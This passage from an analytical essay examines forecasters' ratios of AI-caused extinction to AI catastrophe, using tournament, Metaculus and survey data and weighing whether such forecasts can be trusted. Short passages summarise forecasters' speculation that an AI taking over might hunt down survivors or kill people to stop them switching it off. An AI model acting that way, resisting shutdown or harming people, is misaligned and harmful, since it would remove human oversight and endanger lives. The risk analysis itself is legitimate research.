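In the weighted rows, forecasters with better track records count for more. The 2021 figures come from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* by Tamay, the user who wrote the questions. Across the five readings, the probability of an AI catastrophe varied more than fourfold, while the ratio stayed between about a half and three-quarters.

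That stability is partly an illusion, because answers to the conditional question vary so widely that a few people joining or changing their minds can move the median a long way. In early 2025, the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 87.5%. The median was 68% in about October 2024, when 226 people had answered Tamay's question. Metaculus later showed 57% with 230 forecasters, and then 45% with 241.

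A 95% loss is easier to reach than extinction, so these ratios are also higher than the tournament's would be for the same beliefs. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), a separate Metaculus question by the user lbiii, uses the tournament's threshold, and the median of its 76 forecasters was 2%. Dividing that by the 13.2% for catastrophe gives 0.15, close to the tournament superforecasters' 0.18. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters put existential risk from all causes at 2% by 2100. Extinction by AI can't be more likely than that, so the ratio for extinction was at most 2% divided by 9.7%, or 0.21, compared with 0.77 for a 95% loss. Different people answered the different questions, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference between the ratios.

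The highest ratio of all is exactly 1, from the two equal medians in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey.

### AI compared with other hazards

The same division works for the other dangers in the tournament. These are ratios of superforecasters' medians, again as illustrations:

| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
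| Nuclear weapons | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Engineered pathogens | not asked | not asked | 0.01 |
| Natural pathogens | not asked | not asked | 0.002 |
| Any cause | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Superforecasters expected more than one in six AI catastrophes by 2100 to cause human extinction, compared with roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe for AI is about ten times the ratio for nuclear weapons and fourteen times the ratio for engineered pathogens.

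The row for non-human causes is a check on how much noise the method produces. The mix of large and small asteroids and eruptions will hardly change this century, so the ratio should be about the same at every deadline, but it falls from 0.15 to 0.09. A shift of that size in another row may therefore be noise, but the eighteenfold rise for AI and the ninefold rise for nuclear weapons are far larger.

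The pathogen rows, which come from the separate survey, deserve less trust than the others. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological results with the Institute, says that participants didn't explain these answers in writing or have a chance to debate them, whereas they spent months on the questions about AI and nuclear weapons.

Metaculus forecasters rank the hazards similarly, although all their ratios are for a 95% loss. In September 2024, forecasters answering Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe would be this severe, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe and 5% for a nuclear one. Tamay's weighted figures for 2021 imply 47% for AI, 7% for nuclear war, 4% for biotechnology and 1% for climate change. The ratio for AI is several times higher than the others in both years, as it is in the tournament. People who disagree about the level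 of the ratio still tend to agree that AI catastrophes are much more likely than nuclear or biological ones to cause extinction or come close to it.

An Astral Codex Ten post suggests that participants may have thought AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The post points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter that followed. Even the worst pandemic might miss some islands and some uncontacted tribes in the Amazon.

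The tournament's teams argued over this point in the written explanations that Hadshar quotes. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold. Another compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that they would be no threat to an AI, so it would have no reason to put effort into killing them. Other forecasters thought an AI might kill everyone, even on remote islands, without hunting anybody. For example, it could lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. Others thought it might invent weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

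Superforecasters expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. They gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and about 1.75 percentage points of that was for disasters short of extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests they might have been thinking of a war against AI that humans win, an AI that helps terrorists build a biological weapon but lacks the ability or the will to kill the survivors, or an AI that defeats humanity but lets people go on living in some form.

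### Three ways to average a ratio

All the tournament ratios above divide one group median by another. The result can be far from what a typical forecaster believes, as three invented forecasters show:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Ben | 2% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| Carla | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |

The median probability of catastrophe is Ben's 2% and the median probability of extinction is Anna's 0.4%, so the ratio of medians is 0.2, which matches none of the three forecasters' own ratios. The median of their own ratios is Anna's 0.4, twice as high. The mean probabilities are 7.67% for catastrophe and 5.47% for extinction, so the ratio of means is 0.71.

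The ratio of means is so high because it weights each person's ratio by her probability of catastrophe:

(1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.8) / (1 + 2 + 20) = 0.71

Carla gets 20/23 of the weight, or 87%, because she gave catastrophe a much higher probability than Anna or Ben did. Suppose an economist thinks the three are equally likely to be right and then learns that a catastrophe has happened. The economist should now trust Carla far more than the other two, and should put the probability that the catastrophe is total at 0.71.

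The ratio of means is the right choice for an economist who averages the forecasters' probabilities into one distribution. An economist who wants to model a typical forecaster could use the median of ratios, or better, keep each person's two answers together and run the model once per person. Neither purpose justifies using the ratio of medians. Its main advantage is that published medians are easy to find. It also can't exceed 1 if the same people answered both questions consistently.

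In the tournament, the ratio could differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from means or medians. Among participants who gave AI extinction a probability above zero, the mean was 0.12% a year and the median was 0.013%, about nine times lower. A few participants with very high estimates pull the mean up. They probably pull up the mean for catastrophe too, but without that figure, their effect on the ratio is unknown.

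This also complicates the comparison with Metaculus. Each Metaculus forecaster states the conditional probability directly, so the community's 50% is a median of individual ratios, whereas the tournament superforecasters' 0.18 is one median divided by another. The two numbers would probably differ even if the same people had produced both using the same threshold.

### Individual ratios in the public data

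Anyone can calculate each forecaster's ratio from the tournament's public data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, which contains the tournament's data and code, includes the anonymised forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. The user IDs show who was a superforecaster and what each expert specialised in. The method would be to match each person's final answers on AI catastrophe and AI extinction for the same deadline, divide the extinction probability by the catastrophe probability, and take the median for each group. No published analysis appears to report the result.

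Some of the answers would need special handling. Seven of the 163 forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. A person who gave zero for extinction and 1% for catastrophe has a ratio of zero, but a person who gave zero for both has no ratio, and leaving out such people would tilt the sample towards those who take AI risk more seriously. Other answers are so close to zero that the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Someone who gives one in a trillion for extinction and one in ten thousand for catastrophe has a ratio of one in a hundred million. Such answers would have little effect on a median, but they would strongly affect an average of logarithms, which forecasting researchers often use for small probabilities.

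The AI experts would supply at most 29 ratios, but the data would still show whether most superforecasters had ratios near 0.18 or whether that figure came from combining one group close to 0 with another close to 1. If forecasters were divided this way, a single severity distribution with a ratio of 0.18 would describe almost none of them, and it would be better for an economist to run the model separately for each group.

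## Why the ratio varies

The superforecasters' extinction ratio rose from 0.01 for 2030 to 0.18 for 2100. They may have believed that a late AI catastrophe is more likely than an early one to kill everyone, in which case an economist modeling the next few years needs a lower ratio than one modeling the whole century. Or they may have had trouble putting numbers on very unlikely events. The 2030 ratio would then mean little, and the differences between dates would be mostly noise that a model shouldn't reproduce.

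### Answers about very small probabilities

The best evidence that people struggle with small probabilities comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with the general public, which its research director described in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

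The Institute then asked members of the same sample again, using a different format. It showed them about ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI median had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so the new format lowered it by a factor of 600,000.

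A ratio can stay nearly the same even when the answers change this much. In percentages, the public's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.4 of its estimate of the risk from all causes (2% divided by 5%). In the "1 in X" format, the ratio was 0.5. It hardly changed because both estimates fell by similar factors, each more than half a million. But both questions were about extinction, and people may not treat catastrophe and extinction so similarly. The new format also lowered the public's estimates of catastrophe. Unless it lowered them by the same factor as the estimates of extinction, it changed the extinction ratio too.

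In a further test, the Institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples. Several people then picked the lowest number left. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people might be bad at small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Someone who picks the lowest number for both catastrophe and extinction has a ratio of 1, even if she believes catastrophe is more likely than extinction.

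Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the odds that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After Karger told her the odds for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that he gave as correct. This is one person and one question, but early results from a few hundred participants in a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, who studies forecasting, also suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about unlikely events than others.

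When Karger gave the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting under the Institute's announcement of the tournament results, expected the format to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, they would still be far steadier than the public. To test whether the format or the examples had changed the public's estimates, another commenter suggested showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

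Errors near zero also tend to be overestimates. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.01% can easily overstate it by a whole percentage point but can't understate it by more than 0.01 points. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this "end-of-scale effect" as one reason people overestimate rare events. Extinction is less likely than catastrophe, so the same error inflates its probability proportionally more and raises the ratio. Suppose a forecaster believes 1% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, a ratio of 0.01, and overstates both by 0.2 percentage points. Her answers are then 1.2% and 0.21%, a ratio of 0.175.

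Rounding can push the ratio either way. In these invented cases the forecaster rounds honestly to the nearest whole percent or the nearest hundredth of a percent:

| Belief: catastrophe | Belief: extinction | True ratio | Answers after rounding | Ratio of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.25 | 2% and 1% | 0.5 |
| 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.17 | 2% and 0% | 0 |
| 0.014% | 0.006% | 0.43 | 0.01% and 0.01% | 1 |
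| 0.014% | 0.004% | 0.29 | 0.01% and 0% | 0 |

Many people round small probabilities even more coarsely, to the nearest power of ten. Each answer can then be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, and the ratio by a factor of ten. The superforecasters' 2030 medians seem to be rounded this way, since every one is a power of ten, both for the whole group and for its best scorers. The tenfold gap between the two groups' ratios is therefore a single step on the scale that forecasters seem to have used.

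Extremely low ratios are suspect for another reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a flaw, the true risk could be much higher. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that puts extinction at one in a billion, but allows a 0.1% chance that the argument is wrong and thinks the risk would then be 1%. Her overall probability should be about

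0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times her original figure. A 1% probability of catastrophe would barely change under the same correction. Her ratio would therefore go from one in ten million to about one in a thousand.

### Disagreement over orders of magnitude

On an ordinary chart of the tournament's answers about AI extinction by 2100, most superforecasters cluster near zero. A logarithmic chart, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, shows that their answers differ by many orders of magnitude. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a probability below 1 in 5 million.

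Forecasters disagreed most about the dates with the lowest ratios. The AI experts' answers for 2030 cover about ten orders of magnitude. Their answers for 2050 are less scattered, and those for 2100 are closest together, with all but two of the 29 between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Superforecasters also disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100.

How much of this disagreement carries over into the ratio depends on whether the same people are high on both questions. Let C be a person's answer for catastrophe, E her answer for extinction and r her ratio. Then log r = log E − log C, and the variance of the log ratio is

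Var(log r) = Var(log E) + Var(log C) − 2 Cov(log E, log C)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The covariance is positive if people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other. It equals the correlation between the two sets of answers times the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose the standard deviation of answers on the base-10 log scale is 2 for extinction (a factor of 100) and 1.5 for catastrophe (a factor of about 32). These numbers are invented, but spreads of about this size are common in the tournament data.

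| Correlation | Variance of log ratio | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 2.25 − 0 = 6.25 | 2.50 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 4 + 2.25 − 3 = 3.25 | 1.80 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 4 + 2.25 − 5.4 = 0.85 | 0.92 | 8 |

When the two answers are highly correlated, most of the disagreement cancels out and the ratio varies much less than either answer. The ratio is less certain than either answer if someone divides one group's extinction forecast by an unrelated group's catastrophe forecast, because the two groups' errors are uncorrelated. The ratio of 0.15 from two separate Metaculus questions has this weakness.

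Averaging over many people reduces the error, because the standard error of an average log ratio is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With a correlation of 0.9, an average over 88 superforecasters would typically be off by a factor of about 1.25, and an average over five experts by a factor of about 2.6. If the correlation were zero, the five experts' average would typically be off by a factor of 13. Medians don't follow this formula exactly, but it helps explain why the ratios for the five best-scoring experts vary so much.

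The true correlation is probably high. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If answers about such different dangers are correlated, two answers about AI from the same person should be even more strongly correlated.

It is unclear whether the correlated part reflects what forecasters believe. Some may give higher probabilities because they think civilisation is fragile, and others because they habitually write larger numbers. Few forecasters changed their minds during the tournament, but that doesn't settle the question, because arguments can fail to change either a firm belief or a habit of typing 1% to mean "hardly ever".

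### Contradictory answers to separate questions

The probabilities in the two Manifold markets on AI disasters before 2029 were logically inconsistent. They were 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, which implies a probability of −1% for a disaster that kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people.

In a busy market, someone would have corrected this for profit. A trader could buy "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 44, where each winning share pays 100. At least one share must win, so she would pay 99 and get back 100 or 200. But fewer than 15 people had traded on each market, and nobody took the sure gain of one unit of play money, possibly years away.

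Different groups of professional forecasters contradict each other in a similar way. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In a separate study, another group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear strikes would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the forecast with a death threshold 80 times higher got the higher probability. The five extra years in that forecast are unlikely to explain the difference. People may be reacting to the words "nuclear catastrophe" and paying little attention to the number of deaths.

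A chain of conditional questions, like the one on Metaculus, rules out this kind of contradiction because the forecaster's second answer is the extinction ratio. It also lets forecasters avoid very small numbers. Someone who believes 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.02% for extinction would answer 0.1% and 20%, and people are much better at telling 20% from 40% than 0.02% from 0.04%.

The drawback is that the second question is harder. To answer it well, the forecaster has to imagine that AI has already killed a tenth of humanity and work out what else would then be true. The AI involved is probably more powerful than she expects today, and attempts to control it have probably failed. If she pictures today's chatbots instead, her ratio will be too low. Her answer is also almost impossible to check, because it can be right or wrong only if the catastrophe happens.

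Longer chains have a further problem, which Joseph Carlsmith discussed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). People may be reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the final result. Too few steps have the opposite fault, because they can hide how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith's first four steps, as Hadshar lists them, lead to AI systems that seek power and do enormous damage by 2070:

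0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%

If each of the four answers were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 6.4%, less than half as much. This problem is smaller for a chain with only two links, catastrophe and then extinction.

### Early accidents and later takeovers

The ratio could also rise with the deadline because forecasters expect different disasters at different dates. For the next few years, the most plausible AI catastrophes involve people misusing AI or losing control of something that AI helps to run. One tournament team wrote that even narrow AI could contribute to catastrophe if used in war or in work with nuclear material and pathogens. Another imagined a military computer virus, a successor to the Stuxnet worm, that teaches itself to launch a nuclear war. In such cases people would die from nuclear weapons or pathogens, so extinction should be about as likely as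 in a nuclear war or engineered pandemic without AI.

The argument about remote populations is strongest here. One team noted that a single uncontacted tribe in complete isolation would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme bioweapon. Another team thought killing all but 5,000 people would take so many resources that an AI "would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction". Accidents aren't aimed at extinction, and few human attackers would both want to search every inhabited island and be able to do it.

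By contrast, an AI that took over in pursuit of its own goals could search for survivors. Some teams thought that such an AI might deliberately kill people to stop them from switching it off, or that several AIs fighting each other for control might wipe out humanity as a by-product. Other teams doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places, so even a takeover doesn't imply a ratio of 1.

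Forecasters who believe all this will give a higher ratio for later dates, and this is not a mistake. The overall ratio is the average of the ratios for each kind of disaster, weighted by that kind's share of the total probability of catastrophe. In an illustrative case, misuse and accidents have a ratio of 0.01, about the same as the superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens, and takeovers have a ratio of 0.5.

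| Deadline | Share of catastrophe risk from takeover | Calculation | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2050 | 6% | 0.94 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2100 | 35% | 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.5 | 0.18 |

These match the superforecasters' three ratios exactly, although neither kind of disaster becomes deadlier over time. The pathogen ratio is the only input I took from data, so the match proves only that the explanation can work. With a takeover ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the required shares would be about 3% for 2050 and 19% for 2100.

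Forecasters' views on timing fit this explanation. In 2022 superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists, so an early takeover would have seemed unlikely to them. The 2026 panel expects AGI sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecasts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the mix of causes matters, the 2026 experts' ratio for 2050 should be higher than the 0.04 that superforecasters gave in 2022, and an economist who used the old ratio would understate the risk of extinction.

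The forecasts of the tournament's AI experts provide some further support. The experts' ratio rose only about fourfold between 2030 and 2100, compared with eighteenfold for superforecasters. We would expect a smaller rise if the experts thought powerful AI would arrive earlier than superforecasters did, because takeover would then already make up a good part of the experts' near-term risk.

The nuclear forecasts weaken the case that a changing mix of causes explains the rise in the AI ratio. Superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons also rose, by about ninefold, between 2030 and 2100, and no change in nuclear war over that period compares with the arrival of AGI. Superforecasters may have expected larger arsenals or worse weapons. But if the whole ninefold rise came from the way people answer questions about near dates, and the same distortion affected the AI answers, the changing mix of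 causes would have to explain only a twofold rise for AI. Its true contribution could be anywhere from that twofold rise to the full rise in the AI ratio.

### How a survey could separate noise from belief

Asking the same people the same questions again would show how much of the variation is random. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeatedly questioning a fixed panel can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The Institute's existing expert panel could answer both threshold questions, then answer them again a few weeks later, before there is much news.

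If each answer is a fixed belief plus random noise, the belief cancels out of the change between rounds and only the noise from the two answers remains, so the noise variance of a single answer is half the variance of the changes. Suppose log ratios have a variance of 0.85 across people, as in the last row of the worked case, and the changes between rounds have a variance of 0.64. Noise then accounts for 0.32 of the 0.85, and the remaining 0.53, or 62%, reflects stable differences between people.

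All this requires each person's own ratio, not a ratio of group medians. Stable differences between people could still partly reflect habits, such as always writing 1% for a remote risk. To detect such habits, the survey could randomly assign half the panel to answer in percentages and half to answer as "1 in X", or ask half for two separate probabilities and half for a chain. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also recommends giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% and answer options fine enough to express them.

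To test the changing-mix explanation directly, a survey could ask forecasters for the probabilities of catastrophe and of extinction separately for misuse, accidents and takeover, at each of the three dates. If the mix explains the rise in the ratio, the ratio for each cause should stay about the same from 2030 to 2100 while takeover's share of the risk grows. If the rise comes from forecasters' trouble with small numbers, the ratio should climb within every cause, including misuse.

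This would take 18 questions instead of six, and splitting a risk into causes can change the answers. In earlier experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after they learned the probability of every path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A survey could guard against this effect by asking a random part of the panel only about the total.

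## Whether forecasts of rare disasters can be trusted as inputs

A better survey would show more clearly what forecasters believe, but not whether they are right. An economist who builds a severity distribution from their answers needs the answers to be at least roughly right.

The argument for relying on these forecasts is that policymakers need some number, and nobody has a better source than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had good records or relevant expertise, months to think, and prizes to win. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument most clearly in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it helps terrorists engineer pandemics. Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for that danger and concedes that they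 may be wrong, but writes that "the burden of proof is on others" to show why they "should not form our default".

### The case for a default

Anyone who decides how much to spend on AI safety has to judge, at least vaguely, how large the risk is. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a percentage is the best way to state even a vague judgment. The word "unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, which may call for different decisions. Giving a number also doesn't imply much knowledge, since the probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Alexander grants that people hold their probabilities about AI less firmly than those about Mars landings. His argument is a good reason for forecasters to give numbers, but a government that acts on a number also needs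 some reason to think it is roughly accurate.

Clancy relies on the forecasts because the forecasters had track records, heard from specialists and had incentives to do well. A study of about one million resolved questions on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But it also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and its forecasts looked hours to years ahead, not most of a century. The tournament's incentives were also weakest for later dates, where economists need them most. It offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and relied on reciprocal scoring after that.

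The claim that no better source exists was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In a summer 2026 contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Yet the four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in September 2026 gave a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while human experts gave 5%. If people and machines have similar records, the claim no longer justifies using one set of forecasts over the other by default.

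Nobody knows how well AI forecasters' skill carries over to unusual questions. Alexander's list of open problems begins with conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. The extinction ratio is one such forecast.

### Probabilities without data or theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. They don't object to forecasting as research, and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. But they hold that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for AI extinction.

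Induction works for car insurers because they have records of many similar drivers. Choosing a different set of past accidents might change their estimates by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely humanity is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deducing how severe a disaster would be requires a theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also know from physics roughly what size of impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture, so they can estimate a severity distribution without asking for anyone's opinion. AI researchers have nothing comparable. Some have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming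 that it matches the brain's, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the forecasters' written explanations the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

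Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show skill at judging rare events, so a good record wouldn't make up for a weak explanation. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

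The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny compared with luck. Call G's minimum ε. It matters for only a share ε of the questions, and on those F's average gain in logarithmic score is of order ε, so the gain averaged over all questions is of order ε². The luck in an average of N questions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the gain to show, 1/√N has to fall to about ε², which means

N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

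This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. A test made up only of rare events could be much shorter. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, the chance of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A few hundred questions about rare events could identify a forecaster who habitually answers 1% when the true probability is one in a million. This test would be worth running, but it wouldn't show that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the use of track records on long-range questions an open problem.

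Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about doom may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages unsure forecasters to estimate high, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, they argue, the burden of proof is on the advocates who use high estimates to justify restrictions.

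Clancy puts the burden of proof on the other side. The two views conflict only in part, because Clancy's example is a philanthropist choosing grants and the critics' argument doesn't cover private decisions. They do conflict when a government is considering restrictions on AI. That disagreement is largely about how much evidence a state needs before it limits what people may do, and better forecasting wouldn't resolve it.

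### What the resolved questions showed

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether accuracy on short-run questions could show whose long-run forecasts to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. These covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Institute scored the participants on these questions and compared them with educated members of the public and with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue.

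Superforecasters and field experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This gives some support to using group medians, although even they did not beat the trend.

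Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks, including existential risk. An economist therefore can't settle the dispute between worried and unworried forecasters by siding with the more accurate ones. But the test could have missed a weak correlation, because with 169 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 (1.96/√169) to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

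AI progress badly surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
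| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results may be only weak evidence that the experts deserve more trust about AI. As an illustration, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts by the product of these ratios, about 65 to 1. But a single burst of progress could have produced all four results, and then the odds are nearer 3 to 1. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where that expectation made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

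Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a member of the Institute's expert panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important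 open problems.

Some forecasts were accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another set of predictions and found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

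### Errors about pace and errors about severity

Defenders of the forecasts can answer that a government doesn't avoid a number by refusing to name one. Suppose a safety programme costs $1,000 per person, once, and the government values a life at $10 million, as Jones does. If the government rejects the programme as poor value, it is acting as if the programme would cut each person's risk of death by less than

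1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01%

When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, so they themselves imply a limit of about 0.015% for a techno-optimist.

This answer shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not that governments should take those probabilities from forecasters. The critics want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on the critics' essay that policies should also do good if the risk is high, which again raises the question of how high it might be.

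Defenders can also say that forecasters who misjudged the pace of AI may still be right about how severe a catastrophe would be. Faster progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 more likely, but the extinction ratio depends on other things, such as whether an AI that had already killed a tenth of humanity would look for survivors.

The defence works only for the ratio within each kind of disaster, because faster progress may also change which disasters happen. With the illustrative ratios used earlier for accidents and takeovers, raising takeover's share of the risk by 2050 from 6% to 35% would raise the overall ratio from 0.04 to 0.18.

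Resolved questions provide no evidence about what share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The questions that resolve in 2030 will hardly help. One is about public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which is roughly a millionth of humanity. Reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe wouldn't do much to separate the groups either, since superforecasters gave that outcome 99.99% and AI experts gave it 99.65%. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.003, so the odds in favour of the superforecasters would rise by about a third of one percent. The benchmark forecasts missed, but their accuracy isn't evidence for or against the extinction ratio.

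### Bounds, break-even tests and point estimates

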